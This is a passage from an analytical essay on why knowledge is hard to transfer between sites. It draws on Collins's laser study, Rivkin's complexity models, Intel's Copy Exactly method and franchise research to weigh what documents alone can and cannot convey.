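Some of the authors deliberately left things out. Early articles on the laser were meant mainly to establish priority. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always includes enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Scientists often answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Researchers have much less reason to withhold information from their own colleagues, so a leaked internal document should have fewer deliberate omissions than a journal article. Collins did include internal reports among the written sources that had not been enough, but doesn't say how many laboratories had them or how thorough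 they were.

The best test of a complete document was still under way when Collins published. An American university laboratory was trying to build a laser from a recent article that gave scale drawings, coordinates, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. The laboratory first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were right, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. This suggests that even very detailed instructions left questions open, though it doesn't show whether the laboratory would have failed without the call.

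The British laboratories could also telephone for help when they got stuck, so they had little reason to persevere with documents alone. A competitor with stolen documents cannot call for help and might keep trying for longer. Some laboratories needed little outside help. The British defence laboratory in the study and one in France were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser. Similarly, an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently reproduced the Russian sapphire measurement.

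Collins accepted that the case probably illustrated the argument unusually well. The field was new, so few scientists had learned the relevant skills in their training, and the work involved physical apparatus. Collins thought that theoretical science depends on tacit knowledge too, but he based this claim more on philosophy than on the seven laboratories.

Difficulties like these also fade with time. The Collins paper on sapphire describes how an experiment that depends on tacit knowledge becomes routine. Scientists work out why a step matters and write it down, the skill spreads as people meet, or somebody packages the method into equipment that anyone can operate. Two or three firms were already selling TEA lasers by 1974. The laser study is good evidence that competent people can read everything available about a new device and still fail to build it, but much weaker evidence about what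 experts who already build similar devices could do with a full internal record.

### Rivkin's landscapes

A recipient who has a complete manual and can see what the source does might still fail to copy a practice if it has many parts that affect each other. *Causal Ambiguity, Complexity, and Capability-Based Advantage* treats this complexity as a barrier to learning by trying things out, separate from causal ambiguity, which makes it hard to learn by observing someone else. A recipient who reads a document and then experiments may face both.

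In *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (2000), the business scholar Jan Rivkin isolates the effect of complexity by modeling copying without the usual obstacles, such as scarce resources or retaliation by competitors. He uses an NK model, a type of model biologists first used to study evolution.

*N* is the number of decisions a firm has to make. If each has two options, every added decision doubles the number of combinations, so 12 decisions give 4,096. *K* is the number of other decisions that affect how well each decision works out. If K is 0, each decision has a best option whatever the firm does elsewhere. If K is 11 in a firm with 12 decisions, how well each decision works out depends on all the others.

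Each combination has a result, such as a level of profit. The combinations can be seen as places on a map, with the result as the height of the ground. Two places are neighbours if they differ in a single decision. When K is 0, the landscape is one smooth hill, so a firm that starts anywhere, changes one decision at a time and keeps the changes that help will reach the top.

With interactions, the landscape has more than one peak. Suppose a bakery chooses between a hot and a cool oven, and between a short and a long bake. A cool oven with a long bake wastes 4 loaves in 100, and a hot oven with a short bake wastes only 2. A cool oven with a short bake leaves raw dough and wastes 12, while a hot oven with a long bake burns the bread and wastes 15. A bakery with a cool oven and a long bake will therefore waste more if it changes only one of them. It is on a local peak, which is higher than all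 its neighbours but lower than the highest point, and it can only do better by changing both decisions together.

Finding the best combination of two decisions is easy, but Rivkin shows that as the number of interacting decisions grows, no known method is sure to find the best combination in a reasonable time. Firms that improve one step at a time soon get stuck with a combination that no single change would improve, even though better ones exist.

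A firm could instead copy a successful firm's whole strategy and skip the search. In Rivkin's model, firms that tried this suffered large penalties from small errors. K is the number of other decisions that affect each decision's contribution to the result. With 12 decisions and a K of 0, one wrong decision spoils only its own contribution. With a K of 4, it disturbs about five of the 12 contributions, and with a K of 11, it disturbs all of them. In the last case, a copy with a single mistake does about as well as a combination picked at random.

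Small errors are hard to avoid in a long list. Suppose a factory's process has 500 settings, and the staff copying them make an average of one mistake per 1,000 settings, with each mistake independent of the others. The chance that all 500 are right is 0.999^500, or about 61 percent, so almost four copies in ten would have at least one error. To have a 99 percent chance of a perfect copy, the staff could make only about one mistake per 50,000 settings.

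A factory with one setting slightly wrong will probably do nearly as well as the original if the settings work independently, but that one error could ruin the product if the settings depend closely on each other. Intel's engineers have had trouble from causes as small as a cooling hose and a mistyped recipe.

### Why the advantage peaks in the middle

When a company copies its own practice, the recipient can usually inspect a working original, called a *template*, and compare its copy with it. *Replication* is copying with access to the template, and *imitation* is copying without it. Managers want practices that are easy to replicate but hard to imitate, so that the company can grow without its competitors catching up. It is not obvious that such practices exist, since whatever makes a practice hard for a competitor to copy should also make it hard for a sister factory to copy.

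In a second model, published in 2001 as *Reproducing Knowledge*, Rivkin simulated a replicator with good information about the original and an imitator with poorer information. Simple strategies were equally easy for both to copy, and extremely intricate ones were equally hard. The replicator had a real advantage only at moderate complexity.

The landscape helps to explain this. If there is a single hill, the imitator's poorer information makes it start further from the top, but it can climb the rest of the way by trial and error, so the replicator's head start soon disappears. With a moderate number of peaks, the replicator's few mistakes still leave it on the slopes of the right one, where ordinary improvements lead to the top. The imitator is more likely to start on the slopes of a different peak and get stuck there. In an extremely rugged landscape, even the replicator's few mistakes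 can put it on the wrong slope, so its information, though still better than the imitator's, is no longer good enough to be useful.

A simpler calculation has the same shape. Suppose the replicator copies each setting correctly 99 percent of the time and the imitator 90 percent, and the product works only if every setting is right. The number of settings then stands in for complexity:

| Settings that must all be right | Replicator succeeds | Imitator succeeds | Gap (percentage points) |
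|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 9 |
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 36 |
| 25 | 78% | 7% | 71 |
| 100 | 37% | Almost never | 37 |
| 500 | 0.7% | Almost never | 0.7 |

The gap is widest at about 25 settings. Both usually succeed with far fewer and nearly always fail with far more. These two get only one attempt and no partial credit, unlike the firms in Rivkin's model, so the exact figures don't matter.

The replicator's advantage comes from having better information than the imitator, and the size of that difference determines the level of complexity at which the advantage peaks. If the imitator in the table could get each setting right 95 percent of the time, the maximum gap would shrink to 54 points and occur at about 40 settings. A leaked document could have a similar effect by improving the imitator's information, though how much it helps depends on what it leaves out.

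Patent citations provide some real-world evidence for the pattern. Patents normally cite the earlier inventions they build on, and *Informational Complexity and the Flow of Knowledge across social boundaries* compared how often insiders and outsiders cited a patent. It defined insiders in three ways, as people in the inventor's firm, people nearby, and people in the same technical field. In all three comparisons, the gap was greatest for knowledge of intermediate complexity.

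This is a useful test because patents are public, so unequal access to the document can't explain the gap. The inventor may have helped insiders, but insiders might just have been more likely to hear of the patent or to work on related problems. A citation also doesn't show that anyone got the earlier invention to work.

The result is harder to apply to a particular practice, because "moderate complexity" has no fixed meaning outside the model. Somebody would have to estimate how many of the practice's features affect each other, and if the practice is causally ambiguous, even the people who perform it well may not know.

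### Finding the fault

A failed copy is less of a problem if the recipient can find out what went wrong, but interactions make this harder too. Suppose the southern bakery has copied the northern bakery's method and still burns its bread. Its staff find 20 differences between the two sites that might be responsible, including the water, the baking tins and the age of the ovens. They can leave each difference as it is or change it to match the north.

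If each difference has the same effect regardless of the others, the staff can test them one at a time, and 20 tests are enough, apart from repeats to rule out chance. If the differences interact, the bread may burn only when certain ones occur together, and changing any one alone may be misleading. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and trying them all at one test a day would take nearly 2,900 years. With only two differences, there would be four combinations, which would take four days.

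Real engineers would use their knowledge of baking to rule out most of the differences rather than test a million combinations. They might also assume that at most two differences interact at a time, which leaves 190 pairs to consider. An experienced recipient can therefore get by with far fewer tests than a novice, provided that its assumptions are right.

A recipient with access to the template can also remove as many of the differences as possible without finding out which one caused the trouble. If the southern bakery switches to the northern tins, ovens and water treatment all at once, it can make bread it can sell, even if it never learns why the earlier loaves burned. A recipient with only a manual can match whatever the manual mentions, but it has no original to compare with its copy, so it cannot list all the differences that might be causing the problem.

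## Intel's Copy Exactly method

Intel, the American chipmaker, works out each new manufacturing process in a development fab and then moves it to production fabs elsewhere. Its rule for the move, called Copy Exactly, is to match everything first and find out later, if at all, which details mattered. This is roughly like switching to the northern tins, ovens and water all at once. Intel owns all the fabs, so the development fab has no commercial secrets to keep from the production fabs, and head office can give orders to both.

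Chris McDonald, who managed manufacturing at Intel's Irish fab during its start-up, described the method and the failures that led to it in the company's technical journal in 1998.

### Every fab on its own learning curve

Chipmakers at the time named each process generation after the size of its smallest features, in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). At the 1.5-micron generation, a small group of experts ran each transfer with few rules. The new site had to pass a long series of quality and reliability tests anyway, so engineers used the move to bring in newer machines, new suppliers or better settings, and sometimes a different wafer size. This worked because the process had few enough variables for them to trace a fault when the results came out wrong.

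Transferring a process became harder at the 1.0-micron generation. Intel's engineers now measured individual steps against targets, but most projects concentrated on whether the finished devices worked as intended, and people could still change the steps as long as the devices did. The first production fab was newly built, and its yields roughly matched those of the development line. Towards the end of the second year the two diverged, because engineers on the development line were working on yield while those on the production line were working on volume. The second and third fabs already made other products, and they altered the new process to suit their own equipment and habits. Task forces spent several months helping them catch up, but by then the first fab had moved further ahead. In effect, each fab went through the same learning curve by itself.

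On Intel's 0.8-micron process, a reliability problem delayed a new fab and a new product by three months, and the sites took about a year to reach equal yields. Until then, each working chip cost more at the sites with lower yields.

Gasser (1998), another Intel engineer, concluded from the 1.0-micron generation in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* that uncontrolled innovation by engineers can limit output while a process is moving into production. This resembles Szulanski's finding that eager recipients can make ramp-up worse with unnecessary changes. But the Intel engineers had better reasons than pride for making changes, since companies train and reward engineers for improvements and, as McDonald points out, schools treat copying as cheating.

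Transferring know-how at Intel was also hard partly because plant managers didn't want to give up control, even though they worked for the same company and it had a great deal to gain. In a talk published as Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), Craig Barrett, who ran Intel's manufacturing and later became its chairman, recalled six plants that nominally used the same technology but had different equipment and recipes. Moving a product from one to another was next to impossible. Barrett called a meeting of 21 senior manufacturing executives and told them that every factory would run the same recipe on the same equipment. When one asked whether they could vote on it, Barrett agreed but claimed 22 votes for himself, enough to overrule them all.

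Sources differ on when Intel introduced the method. AP's *When Intel says 'Copy Exactly,' it means it* (2006) dates it to the mid-1980s, while *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) dates it to around 1991. McDonald says Intel developed it for the 0.5-micron generation, and lists an internal document about it from February 1992. The later date fits better with the troubles at 1.0 and 0.8 microns, since Intel is unlikely to have let its fabs work differently from one another if it already had a rule against it.

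### Copying everything that might matter

The rule is to copy "everything which might affect the process, or how it is run", down to the finest detail. McDonald allows exceptions only when an exact copy is physically impossible, as when a European fab has a different electricity supply from an American one, or when a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit.

The rule covers anything that might affect the process, even if nobody has shown that it does. Intel wrote a list of questions and answers for engineers who interpreted the rule too loosely. One question was whether an engineer could use a different pump with fewer bends in the vacuum line, provided that the pressure was the same. The answer was no. The two arrangements might give the same result under ideal conditions, but nobody could guarantee that they would as the equipment aged or while the pressure was changing.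 An engineer who follows this rule does not need to know whether the bends matter, which is useful when the process is causally ambiguous.

Engineers then check the copy against the original at four levels. The bakeries provide a rough equivalent for each:

| Level | What Intel compares | Bakery equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inputs | Gas flows, temperatures, pressures, electrical power | Flour, water, oven temperature |
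| Step outputs | Thickness, resistance and composition of each layer | Weight and texture of the dough after each step |
| Test structures | Simple components, such as capacitors and winding metal lines, that check a group of steps | A small trial loaf |
| Product | Characteristics of the finished chip | The bread on sale |

Before Copy Exactly, people generally thought that matching the last of these was enough. Under the new method, the copy must pass formal statistical tests at each level before the engineers move on to the next. If it fails, they must find the cause and remove it. If they cannot, they go back to the previous level and look for an input they overlooked.

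Engineers at the new fab are not allowed to make a compensating adjustment, which is a second change that cancels out the visible effect of a first. Suppose a layer should be 100 nanometres thick but comes out at 95. Running the step slightly longer might bring it up to 100. But if the real cause is a weak flow of gas, the layer may now have the right thickness and the wrong composition, and a later step may depend on the composition. The engineers would also have hidden the one symptom that could have led them to the fault. McDonald objects that an adjustment can disturb some other property that nobody is measuring.

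Several other procedures keep the sites from drifting apart:

- **Difference forms.** The first machine of each kind at the new site counts as a change to the process. Engineers audit it and fill in a form with any difference from the original, the risks and a plan to correct it, which managers review.
- **Joint audits.** Engineers from the development and production fabs inspect both lines together, and write a plan to correct every difference they find. The audits continue for a period after the transfer.
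- **Shared documents.** Both sites use the same instructions and training material. McDonald stresses that these are the same documents rather than copies, so one site cannot revise its version alone.
- **Simultaneous changes.** When Intel approves an improvement, all the sites adopt it within a week or on an agreed schedule.

The last of these restricts the source as well as the recipient. Production engineers can still suggest improvements, but the development engineers must put them into practice at the same time and can no longer change their own line without the production engineers' support. Once the new fab is producing stably and in high volume, its engineers may lead improvements.

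WikiChip's *Copy Exactly! (CE!)*, which draws on a 2009 Intel quality handbook, says that the method also applies to suppliers, who cannot modify a part once Intel has approved it. A supplier with a better version has to introduce it through the development fab, and Intel then passes it on to production.

From the 0.35-micron generation, Intel extended the method to almost every aspect of its fabs, with joint committees ranging from plant managers to engineers responsible for single pieces of equipment. By 2006, AP found Intel engineers matching the colour of workers' gloves and the type of fluorescent lights. Dan Hutcheson, an industry analyst, told AP that even paint matters because it can give off contaminants. McDonald had warned in 1998 against spending time and money on factors with no effect on the process. That advice is sensible but hard to follow if nobody knows which factors those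 are, and a firm that copies when in doubt will copy some things unnecessarily.

### A hose, a typing error and desert air

McDonald mentions that the length of a hose used to cool an electrode once had a catastrophic effect on a process. Few engineers would think to record that length in a manual, and even fewer would suspect it when the chips failed. Under Copy Exactly, they would have matched the hose along with the rest of the machine, which could have prevented the fault.

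Exact copying also makes it easier to find the cause when something goes wrong. During a 0.5-micron transfer, Intel found a subtle fault in the fine metal lines that connect the parts of a chip. Because most of the process matched a line that worked, the engineers only had to review the exceptions they had approved and look for copying mistakes, which left two possible causes. Within a week, a simple experiment on test wafers showed that somebody had made a typing error when entering a process recipe. McDonald estimates that the traditional approach would have taken many weeks, which is plausible because the number of experiments needed grows quickly with the number of variables that might interact.

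The written recipe was presumably correct, and the typing error happened when someone entered it. A complete document doesn't prevent such mistakes, and the quickest way to notice one is to compare the result with something that works.

A third case comes from Tom Franz, an Intel vice president, who told AP about an Arizona plant that was falling short of one in Oregon in the mid-1990s. The Arizona engineers had skipped several of Oregon's steps for removing moisture because the desert air was already so dry. But Intel's scientists suspected that the dehumidifiers also removed impurities such as ammonia. The engineers therefore added water vapour to make the Arizona air as humid as Oregon's, then removed the vapour with the same dehumidifiers that Oregon used.

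AP does not report how much the plant's results improved, and the explanation about impurities was a theory. Intel could act without confirming it, because restoring the skipped steps would help no matter which of their effects mattered. The episode also shows that adopting the method did not guarantee that staff would follow it, since an apparently harmless local shortcut went unstopped some years later.

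### How good are the results?

Intel moved its 0.5-micron process to two new fabs in what McDonald calls record time. Both matched the yields of the development line, and all three lines then improved together because Intel passed improvements found at one site to the others. By the 0.25-micron generation, new fabs routinely matched the development line's yield from their first trial wafer, and Intel was confident enough to start volume production immediately. Gasser also credits the method with higher output at 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25 microns.

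Copy Exactly also had commercial benefits. Large customers normally insist on retesting chips from a new factory, which costs money and delays sales. According to McDonald, much of this retesting became unnecessary once customers understood the method. Intel could also move products between fabs to use spare capacity, which had been nearly impossible in Barrett's six plants.

McDonald and Gasser both worked for Intel, and neither had a control group. Intel compared later process generations with earlier ones, and much else had changed in between. In the mid-1980s, Barrett led planeloads of Intel staff around Japanese competitors' factories. After about two years, they concluded that the Japanese had no secret and were just applying statistics and engineering discipline more thoroughly. Intel then trained the whole company in the same techniques, and some of the improvement at 0.5 microns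 may have come from that training. But the training cannot have been enough by itself, because Barrett says manufacturing had improved dramatically by 1990, yet Intel was still analysing yield problems at a fab in an internal document from December 1991.

The choice of fabs matters too. The two that did badly at 1.0 micron were existing fabs with their own equipment and habits, while the two that did well at 0.5 microns were new. It is much easier to copy another fab exactly in an empty building. Even without Copy Exactly, the new fab at 1.0 micron had roughly matched the development line at first. But the fab with the delayed start-up at 0.8 microns was also new, so a new building did not guarantee an easy transfer.

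Later experience with Copy Exactly is mixed. Terwiesch and Xu report that Intel had trouble raising yields on its 0.18-micron Pentium chips, when the method was already well established, while its competitor AMD gained market share with a smoother ramp-up. The comparison is inconclusive, because AMD had previously had several slow ramp-ups. AMD also had less to copy, because it developed a process in a small part of a factory and then extended it to the rest of the same building. Terwiesch and Xu found that almost everyone in the industry knew about Copy Exactly but that most of Intel's competitors preferred to make changes much sooner. Richard Doherty, a research director at the consultancy Envisioneering, told AP there was no scientific evidence that the method gave Intel an edge.

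Copy Exactly probably helped Intel considerably. The failures at 1.0 and 0.8 microns had an identifiable cause, the method removed it, and the gaps then closed. Doherty was right, however, if scientific evidence means a controlled comparison, and the record is not enough to determine how much of the improvement came from the method.

### What Intel used besides documents

Copy Exactly produces a vast amount of paperwork, but it depends on several things that no document contains, most obviously an original fab that is still running. Three of the four levels of matching compare the new fab's output with the old one's, and the audit covers both production lines. When an unexpected difference turns up, engineers can go back to the original fab and measure something they had not thought to measure before.

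The method also requires both sites to take measurements in the same way. If one fab measures a layer's thickness at the centre of the wafer and the other measures it near the edge, engineers may see a difference between identical layers or miss a real one. McDonald says Intel created standards to make such comparisons possible.

According to AP, employees from around the world spent more than a year at the development fab in Oregon, each learning a small piece of the new process to take home. Dave Aires, who managed one of the Arizona fabs, explained that the process included what people did and how they interacted with the machine, as well as the specification and the machine's program. Reading a manual takes far less than a year, so Intel evidently thought its engineers were learning something else. Training people for that long is also expensive, though McDonald doesn't say what the method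 cost.

Finally, Intel had authority over the development fab, so it could order that fab to hold back a change until the production fab was ready. If a recipient lacks that authority, its documents become a little more out of date with every improvement at the source.

A competitor who obtained Intel's shared documents would therefore have the settings and could try to match the physical inputs. If the documents included the original plant's measured results, the competitor could also compare its own layers and test structures with those. But it could not ask the original plant's staff about details such as the length of the hose. It is unclear how much this would hurt the competitor, because Intel used documents, visits and a running original plant together, and its record does not separate what each contributed. Intel's spending on visits and a running original suggests that it did not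 trust documents alone, but Intel did not test whether documents alone would have been enough.

### Learning versus changing the recipe

Terwiesch and Xu show that even a firm with a single factory, and so no other factory to match, may do best to freeze its process for a while. They compare this to learning the piano. Practising a piece makes you better at it, but when you move on to a harder piece, you sound worse until you have practised that too.

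Their model follows two quantities during ramp-up. One is *x*, how well the factory can carry out its current recipe. The other is *Q*, how much the firm has changed the recipe since production began. A higher *x* raises the yield, and a higher *Q* lowers the cost of processing each chip. The main equation describes how *x* changes over time:

dx/dt = αv − βq

Here *v* is the effort the firm puts into learning, and *q* is the rate at which it changes the recipe. The number α is the knowledge gained per unit of effort, and β is the knowledge lost per unit of change. Knowledge is lost because some of what the engineers know applies only to a recipe the factory no longer uses, not because they forget anything.

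Suppose α is 2, β is 5, and the factory puts in 3 units of effort a month. If it doesn't change the recipe, it gains 6 units of knowledge a month. If it makes 1 unit of change a month, it gains only 1 unit of knowledge. If it makes 2, it loses 4 units of knowledge, even though its engineers work just as hard.

In the earlier example of a $10,000 wafer with 500 chips, each working chip cost $25 at a yield of 80 percent. Suppose a change to the recipe cuts the cost of processing each chip, working or not, from $20 to $19, but lowers the yield to 70 percent for six months while the engineers adapt. Each working chip then costs about $27.14 during those months, $2.14 more than before, and $23.75 once the yield recovers to 80 percent, a saving of $1.25. If sales are steady, the factory needs a little over ten months at the lower cost to make up for the six bad months, so the change would save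 money over two years of sales but lose money over one.

In the full model, the firm decides at every moment how much to produce, learn and change to maximize profit over the product's life. The firm should leave the recipe alone and put its effort into learning while its knowledge is below a threshold, and start making changes once its knowledge is above it. This can hold even if changes are free, because they still reduce knowledge. In a numerical example that starts with little knowledge, the best policy is to make no changes for the first two periods, then introduce them, and stop near the end of the product's life, when too little time is left to benefit.

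Terwiesch and Xu conclude that a freeze is most useful under five conditions:

- The firm understands the process poorly when production begins.
- The process is difficult to improve.
- Small changes cause large disruptions.
- The product will sell for only a short time.
- Demand grows steeply to a high peak.

They prove in general that lower starting knowledge delays changes and that greater disruption reduces them. The other three conditions rest on numerical examples. Difficult learning could in principle either encourage or discourage changes, because a firm that learns quickly can recover from a change more easily but may still find that the change doesn't pay for itself.

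In the model, shorter product lives make a freeze more attractive, which counters the argument by suppliers and industry observers that shorter lives had made Copy Exactly out of date. The criticism that Copy Exactly could leave Intel's fabs with old machines holds up better, because Intel insisted on using the development fab's equipment in production. The marketing director of an equipment company complained that Intel had some of the oldest equipment in the business. Suppliers have an interest in selling new machines, but the drawback was real, and in the model a firm accepts it to keep yields high.

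The model shows when freezing a process would be worthwhile if changes destroy knowledge, but it does not measure how much knowledge they destroy in a real fab. It also covers only one factory. Terwiesch and Xu expect that a version with several factories would give further reasons to copy exactly, such as being able to share improvements, as McDonald's does. It might also give a reason not to, because if six plants each do things differently, one of them may find a better method. The Intel Foundation, the company's charitable arm, helped fund the research.

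### When the original isn't ready

McDonald warned against using Copy Exactly while a process is still under development. Developers have to try new things, and the discipline that protects a transfer would get in their way. McDonald thought that even fabs in production should stay matched without necessarily being identical at all times, so that one site could test a new approach before the others adopted it.

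Terwiesch and Xu reach a similar conclusion when they model a pilot plant, which exists to prepare a process rather than to sell chips. In this case the best policy no longer starts with a freeze on process changes, because low yields before launch don't reduce sales and only the quality of the process at launch matters. The plant does best to learn and change the process at a steady pace throughout, as long as it never runs out of relevant knowledge.

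Intel's worst manufacturing trouble of the following decades arose while it was developing its 10-nanometre process. SemiAnalysis' *Intel on the Brink of Death* reports that Intel tried to shrink its features aggressively, using cobalt and quadruple patterning, a way of making lines finer than its printing equipment could draw directly. Yields were bad and took three years to fix. SemiAnalysis puts most of the blame on the company's culture. Copy Exactly could not have prevented this, because an exact copy of a process with poor yields also has poor yields.

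Intel still describes its transfers in similar terms. When it opened an extension to its Oregon development fab in 2022, Intel said that new processes are "transferred identically" from there to its production sites around the world. In an October notice to customers, *Product Change Notification* (2025), Intel certified its manufacturing sites as equivalent for the processors concerned. The notice covers the assembly and testing of finished chips rather than the fabs, and doesn't use the name Copy Exactly. The omission doesn't indicate that Intel has dropped the method, since processor customers have little need to know what Intel calls its internal procedures.

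Intel brought its newest production process, 18A, to Arizona and Oregon at nearly the same time. In April 2025, it announced that the first 18A wafers had run at Fab 52 in Arizona and that volume production would begin in Oregon (Intel, 2025). That autumn, Intel vice president Chris Auth said that production was increasing at both sites (Kinney, *Research note*). Moor Insights & Strategy's *Intel’s Leading-Edge Buildout Showcases What It Takes to Create a Modern Chip* reports that by mid-2026 Intel was also running early production of an improved version, 18A-P, in both states. Moor, which advises Intel, adds that nobody can simply copy and paste when installing equipment in a fab. This is consistent with Copy Exactly, which needs audits and difference forms because installations are hard to copy.

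Yields on 18A have been a problem. John Pitzer, who handles investor relations at Intel, told CTech that progress had been "very unpredictable, very haphazard" before becoming steady. *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that by May 2026 yields were improving by 7 to 8 percent a month, but that Intel did not expect to reach the industry's usual level until early 2027 and was leaving part of Fab 52 idle in the meantime. In July, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report that Intel had fixed the variation in yields from one wafer to the next.

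Judging how well Arizona copied Oregon would require comparing the two sites' yields, which these figures don't allow. Variation between wafers also makes any copy harder to check. Suppose a new fab's average yield is 5 percentage points below the original's. If yields at both sites typically vary by 2 points from wafer to wafer, engineers who test four wafers from each site have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap with an ordinary statistical test. If yields vary by 10 points, they need about 64 wafers from each site for the same chance.

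## What a working original adds to the manual

When a copy went wrong, Intel's engineers could go back to the original fab as a template. A manual covers only the questions its writers expected, but people with access to a running original can also investigate new ones.

Suppose the southern bakery's loaves start to collapse in the second month. The manual covers kneading and oven temperatures, but not how long the dough waits on a trolley in between. Calling the northern bakery may not help, because nobody there has timed the wait. But a southern baker who visits with a stopwatch can find that the dough waits 4 minutes there, compared with 15 at home.

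The template also helps people notice when a copy has drifted from it. If waste in the south rises from 3 loaves in 100 to 6 while waste in the north stays at 2, something has probably changed in the southern bakery. If waste rises at both, the bakers should first check the flour that both bakeries buy. They couldn't tell these two cases apart using a manual that gives only the northern bakery's waste when it was written.

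### The template and the Arrow core

The economist Sidney Winter and Szulanski built a theory of business growth around templates in *Replication as Strategy* (2001). The theory covers companies such as McDonald's that open many similar outlets, a type they found in more than 60 industries. Winter and Szulanski argue that such a company first has to discover its formula, by creating and refining a business model, and only then stabilises the model and copies it on a large scale. Earlier scholars had tended to think of these companies as exploiting a simple formula.

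The template, meaning the working original, differs from the *Arrow core*, a term named after Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that information costs little to send. *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Foss, 2009) describes the Arrow core as the full and correct specification of the features worth copying and of the places where they would work best. A perfect manual would contain exactly this, but nobody has one, and the template only approximates it. A bakery company's template, for example, might be a northern bakery with a certain rising time, a loading method, a dripping tap and a radio that is always on. Some of these affect the bread and others don't. Intel's approach would be to copy them all, including those that make no difference.

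Copying everything has a more serious drawback, which Winter and Szulanski call the replication dilemma. *The Replication Dilemma Unravelled* (D'Adderio, 2014) explains that every change to the copy makes comparison with the original less informative, but delaying changes also delays improvements and adaptation to local conditions. *Getting It Right the Second Time* (Szulanski and Winter, 2002) advised managers to copy first and modify the practice only once the copy was working.

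Copying the method before adapting it makes faults easier to trace. If the southern bakery changes the flour, the tins and the rising time before it opens, it cannot easily tell which change, or which copying mistake, is spoiling the bread. If it first copies the northern method until it wastes only 3 loaves in 100, then changes the flour and sees waste rise to 7, it knows to check the flour first.

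### A second look at 122 transfers

This advice seems to hold abroad too, even though customers, laws and habits differ. Jensen and Szulanski (2004), in *Stickiness and the adaptation of organizational practices in cross-border knowledge transfers*, analysed 122 transfers and found that changing a practice before or during the move made it significantly harder to transfer. They had expected adaptation to make transfers easier, as many managers would.

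Szulanski's 1996 survey also covered 122 transfers, almost certainly the same ones. Both papers include several of the same example practices and omit the full list for confidentiality. They also use the same eight statements about causal ambiguity and the same 14 items on the recipient's motivation. The 2004 paper therefore uses existing data to study a new question. It doesn't provide independent support for the 1996 findings, and it has the same weaknesses, including the omission of abandoned transfers and the reliance on people's memories.

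The questions about adaptation are another problem. One of the seven neutrally asks how similar the recipient's version is to the source's. Three others ask whether the recipient made "unnecessary" modifications, whether it changed the practice against expert advice, and whether differences in its environment forced it into unforeseen changes. A recipient that planned three sensible changes with the source's help would score low on all of these, while one that blundered into three changes would score high. Meanwhile, the questions about difficulty include whether people planned the transfer carefully and whether the recipient had to correct unwelcome side effects.

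Some of the correlation may therefore come from the wording. Some may also arise because a recipient whose transfer is going badly has more reason to start changing things. The study is decent evidence that ill-advised changes accompany difficult transfers, but much weaker evidence about well-chosen ones.

### Franchises that departed from the plan

Franchises are easier to study because researchers can count shops instead of relying on questionnaires. In *Presumptive adaptation and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer*, Szulanski and Jensen (2006) followed the transfer of franchising know-how across a border. They define presumptive adaptation as changing a practice so much that the original no longer helps diagnose faults. People who do this presume they can make the modified version work without consulting a working example. In the study, presumptive adaptation stalled the franchise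 network's growth, while staying close to the original practice led to very rapid growth.

*Growing through copying* (Szulanski and Jensen, 2008) extended the work to 23 countries. According to BYU News' *When innovation hurts*, the company was Mail Boxes Etc., which sold each *master licensee* the right to build a network of franchises in a country. Each licensee received a 52-week plan with 335 steps. Licensees who followed about 33 more steps, or 10 percent of the plan, had 20 more stores after eight years. The average licensee followed about half the steps, and following all of them was associated with 163 more stores than average.

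These two figures don't fit on a straight line. Going from half the plan to all of it is five increases of 10 percentage points, which at 20 stores each would add 100 stores rather than 163. The benefits may grow as a licensee gets closer to a full copy, as they would if the steps depended on each other. But an estimate for perfect compliance also depends heavily on how the statistical model treats the most faithful licensees, so the smaller figure is safer to use.

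Two countries illustrate what may have happened. The Austrian licensee thought the Austrian market was too different from America's for the plan to work unchanged, and looked for more educated franchisees who could innovate. These people wanted a higher return on their investment than the altered business provided, so fewer candidates came forward and growth slowed. The Canadian licensee also doubted that the American model was ideal, but copied it exactly for four years before adapting it. Canada became the company's second-largest network.

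The correlation may exaggerate the benefit of copying. A licensee with more money and better staff would probably complete more steps and open more stores. Some of the steps presumably involved recruiting franchisees, and a licensee who couldn't find any would have missed those steps *because* the network wasn't growing.

The study also suggests that manuals can be useful. It measured how closely people followed a written plan, and licensees who followed more of the 335 steps did better, although Jensen told BYU News that nobody knew for sure which steps were important. A document can evidently be valuable even when the people who wrote it don't understand why it works, provided that the reader is willing to follow instructions that seem pointless. The licensees did have one advantage over a thief, because the company they had paid wanted them to succeed.

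Winter, Szulanski, Dimo Ringov and Jensen published the largest study, which looked at individual shops, in 2012. It has the same main title, *Reproducing Knowledge*, as Rivkin's paper on replicators and imitators. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success* describes an earlier, 2007 version, which covered nearly 2,500 outlets of an American franchise in business services, office supplies and photocopying. All opened between 1991 and 2001, and 111 closed in that period, after an average of 3.4 years.

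Headquarters recommended 12 products and specified how much each should contribute to sales, from 36 percent for the first to 2 percent for the last. The researchers compared this mix with each outlet's actual revenue, allowing for the outlet's size, past growth, changes of owner and nearby competitors. An outlet that was one standard deviation further from the recommended mix had twice the risk of failing. The risk was also twice as high when the share of revenue from products not on the list was one standard deviation higher.

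About 4 percent of the outlets closed, so an outlet whose risk doubled because it strayed by a standard deviation might still have had only about an 8 percent chance of closing. The researchers had no data on costs, so they could not rule out that the outlets that strayed and survived were more profitable than the others.

It is also hard to know why an outlet's mix differed. Customers near a university might want more photocopying. The researchers point out that the outlets with unusual mixes tended to sell products that weren't on the list, which suggests that their owners had chosen to depart from the template. But an owner may make that choice because the standard products aren't selling. Controlling for past growth deals with only part of this problem, because an owner can see trouble coming before it appears in the accounts.

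The franchise in this study sounds a lot like Mail Boxes Etc., so the results for shops and for national networks may come from a single company. Much the same researchers carried out all of these studies. The findings agree, but they are less independent than a reader might assume from the number of papers.

### Rank Xerox

The franchise studies tested whether recipients should copy closely, but not whether they need a template to copy from. The case of Rank Xerox, the copier company's European subsidiary, tests the second question.

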